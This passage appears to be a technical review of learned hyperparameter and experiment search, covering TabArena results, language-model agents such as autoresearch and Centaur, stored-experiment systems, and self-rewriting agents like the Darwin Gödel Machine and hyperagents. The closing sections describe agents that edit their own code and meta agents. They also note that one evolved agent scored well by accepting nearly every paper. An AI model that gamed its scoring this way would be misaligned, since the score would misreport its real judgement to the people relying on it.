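A language model's pretraining data is a kind of run history, but nobody outside the developer can list its contents. It may include the test task, discussions of which models work well on it, or a public leaderboard. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* examined five papers on language models for tabular data. All five used public datasets that were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, and none checked for this. Earlier research showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce many popular tables word for word, and that language models did better on datasets they had seen in training.

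A good way to test for prior knowledge is to examine the model's first proposal, made before any run on the new task. Chan and Mora Jimenez found that their model's typical first proposal was better than 91.7% of 60 random configurations. They also tested the effect of changing only the description of the equation. With one description the model chose a learning rate of 0.001 in 80% of its first proposals, and with another in 39%, regardless of which equation it was working on. This shows that the model responds to the description, but not whether it understands such problems in general or remembers this one.

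Several checks can help separate the two:

- Use private tasks, or tasks published after the model's training data ends. Gideoni and colleagues noted that the data for their language models ended months before the results they were trying to match came out.
- Remove the dataset's name and replace meaningful column names with neutral ones. Memorisation seems to matter most where such clues are present.
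- Ask the model to continue a few rows of the table. If it can do so word for word, the dataset should not be in the test.

Neutral names also hide information that a model could legitimately use. A model that knows hospital readmissions are usually rare might sensibly choose settings for unbalanced data, so a lower score after renaming is ambiguous. New or private tasks are the stronger check.

### How many tasks, and when the history pays for itself

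The number of held-out tasks depends on the size of the gain and on how much it varies from task to task. Suppose the builder wants to detect a mean reduction in regret of 0.03, and the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks. On the usual reporting scale, a gain of 0.03 is 3% of the gap between the median and the best configuration. The usual formula is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) · σ / δ)²

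where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the gain. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. Then

n = (2.80 × 0.10 / 0.03)² ≈ 87.2

which rounds up to 88 tasks. TabArena has 51, enough to detect a gain of about 0.039 under the same assumptions. Detecting a gain of 0.015 would take about 350 tasks.

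Running several seeds per task somewhat reduces the number of tasks needed. If the standard deviation of 0.10 combines 0.08 from real differences between tasks with 0.06 from chance within each task, averaging four seeds lowers it to 0.085, and 64 tasks are enough. Adding more seeds can't bring the number of tasks below 56, because the differences between tasks remain.

Such a test takes a lot of computation unless the scores already exist. Comparing two methods on 88 tasks with 200 runs each takes 35,200 runs, and five repeats take 176,000, which is why so much research relies on stored tables of scores. For search spaces too large to tabulate, Lindauer and Hutter suggest surrogate benchmarks, in which a model fitted to a sample of real results predicts the rest. One such model was fitted to about 60,000 trained architectures from a space of more than 10¹⁸. A ranker might exploit errors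 in the model's predictions, so the builder should confirm the main result with some real runs.

A ranker can pass this test and still not be worth building. A history of 16 tasks with 500 configurations each costs

16 × 500 = 8,000 runs

If the ranker then saves 80 runs on every new task, it repays this after

8,000 / 80 = 100 tasks

The figure of 80 is close to a published one. In the CASH experiments of Witting and colleagues, the ranker ABLR needed 149 runs to reach the regret that their own model reached in 73, a saving of 76. But both methods are learned, so the saving over a well-tuned fixed method could be different. At 76 runs saved per task, a learned method would need more than 2,400 new tasks to save as many runs as it takes to build a complete table the size of TabArena's, which has about 185,000 scores. Anyone who can download the table doesn't have to do those runs.

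Maintaining the history delays the break-even point. If the service uses 20 of the 200 runs in each search on random configurations, to keep the history useful for later rankers, the net saving falls to 60 runs per search, and it takes 134 tasks to recover the runs used to build the history. New configurations also require runs. The service saves runs only if users stop early. A user who always uses all 200 runs gets a slightly better model instead, and would have to decide how much that improvement is worth.

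### What each result would show

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker beats random search but not tuned Bayesian optimisation | The ranker uses some information | Whether history helps |
| Ranker beats tuned Bayesian optimisation but only ties with average ranking | History helps | Whether the trained model adds anything |
| Ranker beats both on new families and later dates | History helps, and the trained model adds to it | Whether updating the ranker helps further |
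| Shuffled history works as well as the real one, within a narrow interval | The gain has another source | Which source: the search space, the log's choice of configurations or prior knowledge |
| Regret falls as past tasks are added | The ranker learns from the history | Whether the gain repays the cost |
| Updated ranker beats its frozen copy on the same later tasks | Replacement helped in this chain | Whether it would in another chain, and whether the building process improved |
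| New building process beats the old one from the same start, at equal cost, in several chains | The system has become better at improving its rankers | Whether the next change to the process will help too |
| A language model's lead disappears on new or private tasks | Memorised tasks probably explain much of the lead | How well the model would do with better feedback |
| No clear difference, with a wide interval | Very little | Whether there is a useful gain, no gain or a loss |

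## How learned search has compared with fixed search

Few published experiments give every method the same tasks, candidates and budget while also varying the amount of history available from past runs. The TabArena study that Witting and colleagues published in November 2026 does so. Most other recent comparisons involve language models that choose or write the next experiment, and these comparisons rarely separate the value of past runs from that of the model's other knowledge.

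### The TabArena results

Witting and colleagues split the 51 datasets into five groups. Each group of about ten served in turn as the test set, while the learned methods trained on the other forty or so. After its 200 runs on a test dataset, each learned method returned to its trained state, so nothing carried over to the next.

The table gives the average regret over the whole search, multiplied by 100. On this scale, 0 is the best score available for a dataset and 100 is the median.

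| Method | Uses earlier tasks | CASH, 23 algorithms | XGBoost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on past scores | Yes | 12.19 | 9.84 |
| Linear model on settings | No | 14.59 | 12.79 |
| MeanMMR | Yes | 14.60 | 14.92 |
| ABLR | Yes | 15.47 | 9.02 |
| Active testing | Yes | 16.54 | 16.63 |
| Average ranking | Yes | 17.56 | 25.03 |
| Random forest on past scores | Yes | 18.53 | 11.29 |
| Random search | No | 19.45 | 16.86 |
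| Gaussian process on settings | No | 20.25 | 13.61 |
| Gaussian process on past scores | Yes | 23.73 | 13.40 |
| Random forest on settings | No | 28.59 | 13.46 |
| RGPE | Yes | Too slow to run | 10.57 |

The two versions of the linear model give the clearest measure of the benefit of using results from earlier datasets. Both use Bayesian ridge regression, expected improvement and the same list of candidates. They differ only in whether the model's input is a configuration's scores on earlier datasets or its settings. Using past scores instead of settings lowered regret from 14.59 to 12.19 on CASH and from 12.79 to 9.84 on XGBoost, and both differences were statistically significant.

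Past scores did not help every method. ABLR, active testing and average ranking all had access to them, but on CASH all three did worse than the linear model that used only settings. MeanMMR tied with it. The Gaussian process did no better with past scores than with settings. Witting and colleagues think the linear model succeeds because the scores on a new dataset are close to a weighted sum of the scores on old ones. A more flexible model would have to learn that pattern from a few dozen runs.

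Two standard fixed methods, the random forest and the Gaussian process that learned from settings, also did badly on CASH, where both had higher regret than random search. The software also mattered. A simpler Gaussian process from another library did better on CASH than the one in the table, though not as well as the linear model that used past scores.

The best choice depends on how many runs the user has time for. On CASH, average ranking started very well, and other methods overtook it only after about ten runs. Active testing, which starts from the same top configuration, stayed ahead of the linear model based on past scores for about twenty runs. A hospital with time for only ten runs could therefore do well with a list of configurations ranked by past average. Witting and colleagues note that their model could also start from the top of that list, but they left this out so that the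 two versions of each model would differ only in their inputs.

The linear model also needs less computing time. On CASH, it took 2.7 seconds per dataset to choose all 200 runs, while the Gaussian process on settings took 1.8 hours. The Gaussian process therefore spent about 32 seconds on each choice, which is a minor delay if each run takes an hour but a large one if each run takes a minute.

### Where history helps most, and what it costs

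Witting and colleagues conclude that history helps more on CASH than on XGBoost, and results from the simplest methods support this. Average ranking had 10% lower regret than random search on CASH but 48% higher regret on XGBoost. One likely reason is that some algorithms are better than others on most datasets, so even a crude average is useful, while the best settings for a single algorithm depend more on the dataset. The other is that a surrogate that learns from settings has far more inputs to model on CASH.

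Comparing the best learned method with the best fixed method gives a different answer, with a gain of 16% on CASH (from 14.59 to 12.19) and 29% on XGBoost (from 12.79 to 9.02). Both findings can be true, because a simple average of past results is already useful when there are 23 algorithms to choose from. When there is only one, past results help only a method that adapts to the new dataset, but they can help it a lot.

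History was also much cheaper to collect for XGBoost. ABLR had the lowest regret there as soon as it had results from one earlier dataset, which takes 201 runs. On CASH, a complete table for the 16 or so earlier datasets that the linear model needed to overtake the best fixed method takes

16 × 3,623 = 57,968 runs

Witting and colleagues expect researchers who submit to public leaderboards to do much of this work, since those who submit a new algorithm to TabArena supply its scores on the benchmark's datasets.

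The compute needed for learning was a far bigger problem for VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google presented in 2022. VeLO is a learned optimiser, a small neural network that replaces the formula for updating another network's weights during training. Training it on a wide range of practice problems took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and its developers said it needed no tuning. In 2023, Fady Rezk and colleagues tested it independently on a standard benchmark. They found that it had an important setting that needed tuning for each problem, that it was no faster than competing optimisers, and that it did not reliably find better solutions. Later work has concentrated on reducing the compute needed for training. In 2025, Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues presented Celo, a learned optimiser trained in 24 GPU-hours, and reported that it beat tuned conventional optimisers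 on problems unlike those in its training.

### Language models that choose the next run

A language model that proposes configurations draws on its pretraining data, which usually contains nothing from the system using it. If the model beats a fixed method, prior knowledge helps, but the system's own run history may still add nothing.

The best-known example is *autoresearch*, a small public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It tries to improve the training script of a language model with about 50 million parameters:

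1. A large language model reads the best script so far and the results of earlier experiments.
2. It writes a changed version of the script.
3. The computer runs the new script for five minutes on one graphics processor and scores the trained model on text it has not seen.
4. If the score improves, the new script becomes the starting point for the next change. Otherwise the old one stays.

The score is *bits per byte*, the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of the text. A lower score is better, because better predictions need fewer bits. The default script scores about 0.991, and Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 runs.

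Ferreira and colleagues used this problem in March 2026 for their 24-hour, three-seed comparison of nine methods. They extracted 14 settings from the script automatically and chose a range for each by hand. Four conventional methods searched these ranges, as did an agent that proposed settings directly and two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. Another agent could rewrite the script freely, as in the original program. The ninth method, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES. Most tests used Qwen3.5, a family of models with downloadable weights, and some used stronger commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6.

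| Method | Language model | Bits per byte, mean ± standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 13% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent that edits code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
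| SMAC | None | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent that edits code | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as in the original paper | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, version for Optuna | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

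With the 27-billion-parameter model, every method that relied on the language model alone did worse than TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. The agent that edited code came closest, but the conventional methods reached a similar score about four times faster. With Opus 4.6, the same agent practically tied with TPE. The difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error, which is too small to tell from three seeds which is better. The two also searched different spaces, since the agent could change any line of the script and TPE could change only 14 numbers.

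Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of configurations. LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search, even though it had access to the history of its runs, including the failed ones in the version that follows the original paper. The researchers take this as a sign that small and medium-sized language models lose track of earlier results in a search. But avoiding crashes did not ensure a good score. The agent limited to 14 settings almost never ran out of memory, yet it had the worst score because it made tiny changes and stayed near its starting point. SMAC did well even though it lost more than a third of its runs.

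### How Centaur divides the work

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every run. For 30% of runs, the language model receives that proposal, along with the centre, width and shape of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best configurations and the last 20 runs. It can then replace the proposal. The 27-billion-parameter model replaced it every time, and the 0.8-billion-parameter model 95% of the time. CMA-ES learns from the result whether or not its proposal was replaced, so the language model's configurations also influence its later proposals.

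In one run, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and an attention pattern in which every layer attends to the full text. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to an attention pattern that uses less memory. It also raised one learning rate. The resulting configuration achieved the best score up to that point. CMA-ES would have to find such changes by trial and error.

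The evidence that the language model caused Centaur's success is mixed. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, the model chose 32% of the runs and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those of CMA-ES. Its proposals may still have helped indirectly by moving CMA-ES to a better region. The three searches with the 27-billion-parameter model also ended much closer together than the searches with CMA-ES alone.

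Centaur's score depended heavily on the share of runs given to the language model. When the 27-billion-parameter model chose 80% of the runs, the score worsened to 0.9902, far behind CMA-ES on its own. When the 0.8-billion-parameter model chose only 10%, Centaur reached 0.9744, almost as good as its 0.9739 with Opus 4.6 at 30%. The 10% result comes from two seeds, but it suggests that a much smaller model might provide some of the advantage of Opus 4.6 if its share of runs is better chosen.

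### What changed with more seeds and newer models

By May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues had run more seeds and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new results weakened some of the original conclusions. TPE averaged 0.9755 over eight seeds, better than the 0.9768 in the paper. The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9753 over five seeds, which put it slightly ahead of TPE instead of slightly behind, but the difference could still easily be due to chance.

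The agent limited to 14 settings improved most. It came last with Qwen3.5 but scored 0.9757 with Opus 4.6 and 0.9752 with Opus 4.7, about the same as TPE. The paper partly attributed such agents' poor results to the restriction to a fixed set of numbers, but the newer results suggest the weaker language model was the main problem.

Centaur with Opus 4.6 kept its lead, scoring 0.9738 over eight seeds. Its one-sided p-value against TPE was 0.055, just above the usual 5% threshold, and this was one of nine comparisons with TPE. If all nine methods were no better than TPE and the comparisons were independent, at least one would do this well about 40% of the time. Centaur did not beat TPE with the newer models, scoring 0.9764 with Opus 4.7 and 0.9780 with Sonnet 4.6 over five seeds each. Either something about Opus 4.6 suits this method or its lead is partly luck.

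Those reruns did not include later models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which other researchers were testing on similar work by July. The reruns also all used one small training problem. Ferreira and colleagues have removed their detailed logs from public view because future language models might train on them and then do well on this problem from memory.

*AgentHPOBench* ran 12 agents and several conventional methods on 30 machine-learning tasks from seven research areas. The agents could use results to improve their settings, but they struggled to keep improving over many rounds and to diagnose problems from complicated logs. Gupta and colleagues found that conventional methods beat open-source language models at designing scientific experiments. A simple hybrid, where a language model suggests promising areas and a nearest-neighbour rule picks experiments close to them, matched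 or beat the other methods.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) removed most of the prior knowledge by giving language models only the allowed ranges and the results of their own proposals, with no information about what they were optimising. The models often searched in nearly a straight line, which either led quickly to a good solution or committed them to a poor direction. This is roughly consistent with the idea that language models contribute to tuning mainly through knowledge of the subject, while conventional optimisers are better at keeping track of the search. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) divides the work differently from Centaur. The language model makes each decision and can consult a Bayesian surrogate first.

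A language model can also receive a run history in its prompt. *In-context meta-learning with large language models for automated model and hyperparameter selection* (2025) compared prompts with and without information from earlier tasks on 22 public prediction contests on Kaggle. The prompts with history gave better results than both the prompts without it and conventional tuning. Because the same kind of language model made the choices with and without history, this comparison tests the effect of history more directly than any of the *autoresearch* experiments. A prompt with shuffled scores would show whether the model used the results or just benefited from a list of sensible configurations.

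### Systems that store their experiments

Several companies now run agents that record their experiments and consult the record before the next one. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta, which has dozens of models that rank advertisements. Trying one idea on one model can take an engineer days or weeks. A-MLE's agent proposes changes, runs the experiments and writes up the results, and a person checks between stages. The agent stores the outcomes in text files organised by technique and by model. Before working on a model, it looks for techniques that have already succeeded on similar models.

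The agent's best results came from this kind of transfer. For example, it tried self-supervised pretraining (first training a model on unlabelled data) on at least eight models, and most of the resulting candidates passed human review. The agent did worse on models whose standard version had recently changed, because its ideas still fitted the old version.

Gao and colleagues report no comparison in which the same agent works without the stored record, so the contribution of history remains unknown. On questions about operating Meta's systems, the full agent answered 68% correctly, compared with 16% for an agent with general tools and 8% for a plain language model. That difference shows the value of company-specific tools and instructions rather than the value of history. A later version of the system, which drew its ideas from more sources, reduced error on one model by 2.56% instead of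 0.44%. To isolate the effect of history, Meta would have to run the same agent with an empty record on the same models, with the same computing budget.

In *Piccolo*, Ling, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a shared "research memory" to develop a family of models that choose among given answers, such as whether to let an agent use a tool. Their agents ran about 600 experiments, using around 6,300 accelerator-hours. Each experiment added its data, settings, results and diagnosis to the memory, and later experiments could start from any saved model.

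In one episode, a new training mixture lowered the score on arts questions from 55.19 to 52.66. The agents found in the memory's records that only 3.1% of the training questions were about the arts, so they tried two new mixtures from the same starting model. The one with more arts material led to an arts score 0.70 points higher than the other. In another episode, the agents took parts of the weight changes from a training run that had made a model worse, applied them in reverse, and got a better model.

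*Piccolo* includes one well-matched test. When the agents replaced 10% of a training mixture with examples chosen to fix the model's known weaknesses, the score was 56.56, compared with 54.45 for random replacements. This shows that choosing data using feedback on the current model works better than choosing it blindly. An agent with only that feedback could have made the same choice, so the test doesn't show whether a memory of hundreds of earlier experiments helps. None of the main comparisons repeats the process without the memory.

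Stored results can also mislead. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a similar system for recommender models, with 1,586 completed evaluations in two applications. Changes accepted by luck alter the baseline there and can create apparent progress that nobody can reproduce, a problem called the "KEEP ratchet". A shared memory could spread the harm further, because a lucky result on one model may count as evidence for trying the same change on others.

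### Training a model on past experiments

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains the language model on results instead of only storing them. The model learns to draft a program for a machine-learning task, improve it, fix it, and combine two programs into one. A separate search program decides which of these operations to use next and on which earlier program. The search program can run with or without the trained model, so the effect of training is easy to measure.

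The model was first trained to imitate 26,259 examples from programs that had run successfully. About two thirds were complete solutions, and the rest were useful steps from longer searches. The model was then trained on new tasks with reinforcement learning, which gave extra weight to the best program in each group of attempts. The tasks came from a collection of 5,758, which excluded the competitions in the main test.

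That test consisted of 22 Kaggle competitions, with three attempts at each and 12 hours per attempt on one consumer graphics card. With the same search program, the original model won medals in 26 of 66 attempts (39.39%) and the trained model in 40 (60.61%). Training raised a smaller model's medal rate from 34.85% to 53.03%. On ten tasks taken from scientific papers, the trained model matched the published result on seven and the original on five.

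This is the strongest evidence among these systems that learning from past experiments helps on new tasks, since the search program and time limit were the same. However, it doesn't show that a system can achieve such gains from its own history alone. The examples for the first stage came partly from stronger language models, so some of the improvement may come from copying their skills. Training one copy of the model only on its own successful programs and another on the stronger models' programs would help distinguish the two sources of improvement.

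The highest figure reported for the search program, 71.21%, comes from a version that also uses advice distilled from public competition material and explores several branches in parallel. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much the advice contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 72.73% with OpenAI's general coding tool Codex and none of this training, which suggests that a much stronger general model can make up for the lack of specialised experience.

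*Frontis-MA1* also compares two ways of remembering results within one task. The older search program tends to give the language model a long, loosely organised history, while the newer one gives it a short record of the relevant ancestors, siblings and errors. With the same trained model, the newer program raised the medal rate from 53.03% to 60.61% and used 42% fewer tokens. The newer search also has a different way of picking the next program to work on, so the change in memory may explain only part of the improvement.

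### Short trials in place of a history

Researchers can predict which experiment is worth a full run by using a run history, or by starting several experiments and comparing their early results. *Try Before You Evolve* (Huang, Feng and Wu, 2026) uses the second method in RecRSI, an agent that rewrites the training code of recommender systems.

Earlier agents of this kind proposed one change, retrained the whole model and kept the change if the recommendations improved. Huang and colleagues ran three of them for five rounds each, on two types of recommender and three datasets. Only 37 of the 90 full training runs led to a change worth keeping. In each round, RecRSI instead works like this:

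1. The language model examines where the current recommender fails and proposes three different changes.
2. Each changed version trains for 15% of the maximum number of steps.
3. The system tests how well each one ranks items for one group of users.
4. The best version gets a full training run, and the system keeps it if it clearly improves the ranking for a second group of users.

RecRSI kept 23 of its 30 fully trained changes. Its ranking quality on the final test data was 16% to 102% higher than the best earlier agent's, depending on the dataset and the type of recommender.

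The trials have to measure the final goal, because early training loss can be misleading. In one round of three changes, the one that produced the best recommendations had a loss of 6.2 after the trial, while the other two had about 1.05. The losses were not comparable because the best change had altered the loss formula. For the same reason, a run history that records only training loss would be of little use for choosing among changes to the training code.

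The main comparison favours RecRSI because it gives each agent the same number of full training runs but doesn't count RecRSI's trials. In each round, RecRSI tests three changes and the current version, each for 15% of a full run's maximum steps, for a total of 60%. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared the agents with one hour of computing time each, on one dataset and one type of recommender, and RecRSI still did best. When they replaced the trials with a random choice among the same proposals, or with a language model's opinion of the code, the final results were worse on average. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from having more proposals.

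RecRSI keeps notes on earlier rounds of the same search but needs no records from other datasets. For a team that tunes a handful of recommenders, short trials probably take less work because they need no such records. A ranker becomes more attractive when there are thousands of similar tasks, or when early results are poor predictors of final ones. A ranker could also cut a hundred proposals to three, with short trials used to choose among those.

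## Agents that rewrite search procedures

Training a ranker changes only its parameters, such as the weights of a linear model or a neural network. The code that fits those parameters, picks the next run and handles failures stays the same. Some recent systems change that code too. An *outer loop*, driven by a language model, edits a search procedure (the *inner loop*), runs the edited version on real tasks, and usually uses the results to decide which edits to keep.

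Measuring an edit takes a lot of compute because each score requires at least one full search. Testing 99 edits on ten datasets, with 200 runs per edit on each dataset, takes 198,000 runs, slightly more than the number needed to fill TabArena's full table.

An early example is STOP, the "self-taught optimizer" that Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2024. STOP is a short program that prompts a language model to improve other programs and is then given its own code to improve. *Dalek* (2026), which reviews this line of work, notes that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

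Three systems from 2026 apply the idea to searches that run experiments. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) lets a language model rewrite the program that controls its own tuning experiments. The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can rewrite both how they solve tasks and how they rewrite themselves. AIDE² (Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, 2026) rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research.

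| System | What the outer loop can change | What stays fixed | When it keeps an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel Autoresearch | The script that runs the search, including how it proposes and accepts changes | Language model, score, number and length of experiments, size of the trained network | If the new script loads without an error |
| Hyperagents | Prompts, tools, memory and control flow, both for solving tasks and for making edits | Language model, tasks, scoring, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule that picks which version to edit | Every version that runs joins an archive, and the better ones are more likely to be edited again |
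| AIDE² | The research agent's search policy, memory, prompts and choice of final answer | Language models, tasks, budgets, the acceptance rule and, in the main run, the agent that makes the edits | If its grade on private data is the best so far |

### Adding search mechanisms to autoresearch

Qu and Lu start from *autoresearch*, Karpathy's loop of five-minute training experiments. They call this plain loop Level 1 and give it 30 experiments per repeat. They then add two further levels:

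- Level 1.5 acts after every five experiments. It freezes settings that the model has changed at least three times without any gain, can unfreeze others, and writes a line of guidance for the next proposals.
- Level 2 acts after the 10th and 20th experiments. In four calls, the language model surveys search methods from other fields, picks one that addresses the weaknesses of the search so far, specifies it and writes the code.

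All levels use the same DeepSeek model. Qu and Lu ran four combinations of levels, with three repeats each. The table shows the change in bits per byte from the starting script, so more negative numbers are better.

| Levels | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 | Repeat 3 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 ± 0.002 |
| 1 and 1.5 | −0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 ± 0.006 |
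| 1, 1.5 and 2 | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 ± 0.030 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 ± 0.031 |

Adjusting the search's parameters gave no reliable gain. Writing new mechanisms as well gave an average improvement five times that of the plain loop. These averages differ by about two standard errors, but with only three repeats each, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.17. The worst repeat with new mechanisms only matched the best repeat of the plain loop.

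Every large gain came from cutting the batch size (the amount of text the network processes before each update) from 2¹⁹ to 2¹⁷ or 2¹⁸. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes. The original value suited a faster graphics card than the one in these experiments. The plain loop first tried a *larger* batch and, after that failed, repeated the attempt instead of trying a smaller one. Level 1.5 made this mistake harder to correct because it froze the batch size after the failed increase.

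The new mechanisms could plausibly have helped here. One repeat used tabu search, which bars the model from returning to recently tried values, and another forced the model to vary different settings in turn. Both found the smaller batch. The repeat that gained little used a bandit rule, which divides attempts among options according to how well each has performed. However, random search over the same settings would probably have tried smaller batches early. Qu and Lu did not include this baseline, so the experiment shows only an improvement over a search that had become stuck.

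The repeats with Levels 1 and 2 raise a more serious doubt. Two of them found the smaller batch, but Qu and Lu's records show that the system had failed to apply the new mechanisms in those repeats. If the failed patches had no effect, the plain loop found the smaller batch in two of six repeats, compared with two of three for the full system. A difference at least that large in favour of the full system would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The two repeats with Levels 1 and 2 that found the smaller batch did differ in some way from the three plain repeats, which made almost identical proposals, but it is unclear how.

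Bilevel Autoresearch also has no test of whether a new mechanism improves the search. It keeps any mechanism whose script loads without an error, so a harmful one would stay in place. It discarded one mechanism, based on Bayesian optimisation, only because the computer lacked a software library. In an earlier trial, a bug made every new script fall back silently to the old one, and the researchers had to throw out the results.

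Rewriting the search procedure added little overhead. Two rewriting sessions took about six minutes and eight calls to the language model, on top of 150 minutes of training, and Level 1.5 needed a few more calls. The plain loop could have run one more experiment in that time, but this would have made little difference, since it ran up to 22 experiments in a row on changes that failed.

### From the Darwin Gödel Machine to hyperagents

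The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM), which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, evolves coding agents. An agent edits its own code, the new version takes a coding test, and the system adds that version to an archive from which it later picks agents to edit again. DGM relies on test scores instead of the proofs used in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Since editing an agent is itself a coding task, an agent that gets better at the test should also get better at editing agents.

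That reasoning fails for other kinds of task, because getting better at judging research papers, for example, doesn't make an agent better at changing its own code. The DGM also has a step that the agent can't edit. In this step, a language model follows a hand-written prompt to suggest one general improvement, based on the agent's code and the log of one attempted coding task. The agent then carries out the suggestion.

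A *hyperagent* removes this restriction. It is one program that contains a *task agent*, which solves the task, and a *meta agent*, which edits the program. The meta agent can therefore also edit itself. The search over hyperagents works like this:

1. Pick one or more parents from the archive.
2. Let each parent's meta agent edit a copy of the whole program.
3. Test the new version on a few tasks, and on the rest only if it does well enough.
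4. Add it to the archive if it runs.

The chance of picking hyperagent i as a parent is proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is its score, α_mid is the average score of the best three hyperagents, and nᵢ is the number of working versions it has already produced. If α_mid is 0.60, a hyperagent that scores 0.60 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 0.50 and has no children gets 0.27, so the search is more likely to pick the weaker but less explored one.

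On a coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 and the original DGM from 0.142 to 0.307. Zhang and colleagues then ran each method five times on two other tasks at once. In *paper review*, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In *reward design*, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking and were tested on writing one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

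| Method | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
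| Existing human-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

In the version with a frozen meta agent, the starting meta agent made every edit. The gap of 0.710 to 0.0 on paper review partly reflects a formatting problem, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. One later version accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent can score about 0.5 with valid answers and no judgement. That leaves about 0.2 of the gap for better judgement. The frozen meta agent typically failed to fix even the format in 100 rounds, which is a real weakness, but a programmer could have fixed it in minutes.

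The reward-design result is less vulnerable to this problem because the starting agent sometimes produced a working reward. The editable meta agent did significantly better on that task too. Many early reward functions still failed for simple reasons, such as referring to variables the simulator does not have.

The comparison with the hand-customised DGM is more demanding because that system also had information about what each task required. Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs per method, the test Zhang and colleagues used can reach the 5% level only if one method does better in all five pairs, so it could easily miss a moderate advantage. A cautious interpretation is that hyperagents did about as well as the hand-customised system without requiring manual customisation.

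Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised DGM often wrote rewards that only made it stand. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348.

### Measuring the ability to improve

The comparison with the frozen version measures the benefit of letting the meta agent change over a whole run. It doesn't compare an earlier and a later meta agent from the same starting point. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, show how different starting points can mislead. If any meta agent gains 0.1 when it edits program A and 0.8 when it edits program B, the gains of an early one that edits A and a later one that edits B will differ by 0.7, although the two agents are equally good. The two runs in the frozen comparison soon contain different programs, which may explain some of the difference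 between their results.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define a separate measure, *improvement@k* or imp@k. A meta agent M, which stays frozen, gets k attempts to improve a task agent A:

imp@k(M, A) = score of the best task agent that M produces in k attempts − score of A

Validation data determine which of the k versions is best, while the formula uses test scores. The researchers picked the hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and reward design whose descendants had improved the most, discounting improvements by 40% for each further generation. They then gave each one 50 attempts at the new task of grading solutions to mathematics-olympiad problems.

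| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The runs in the "nothing" and "meta agent only" rows start from the same task agent, have the same number of attempts, and differ only in which meta agent makes the edits. All five transferred meta agents did far better than any of the untrained ones. This is the clearest evidence in the study that an agent learned something general about how to make improvements. Meta agents from the customised DGM had a median imp@50 of zero on the same task.

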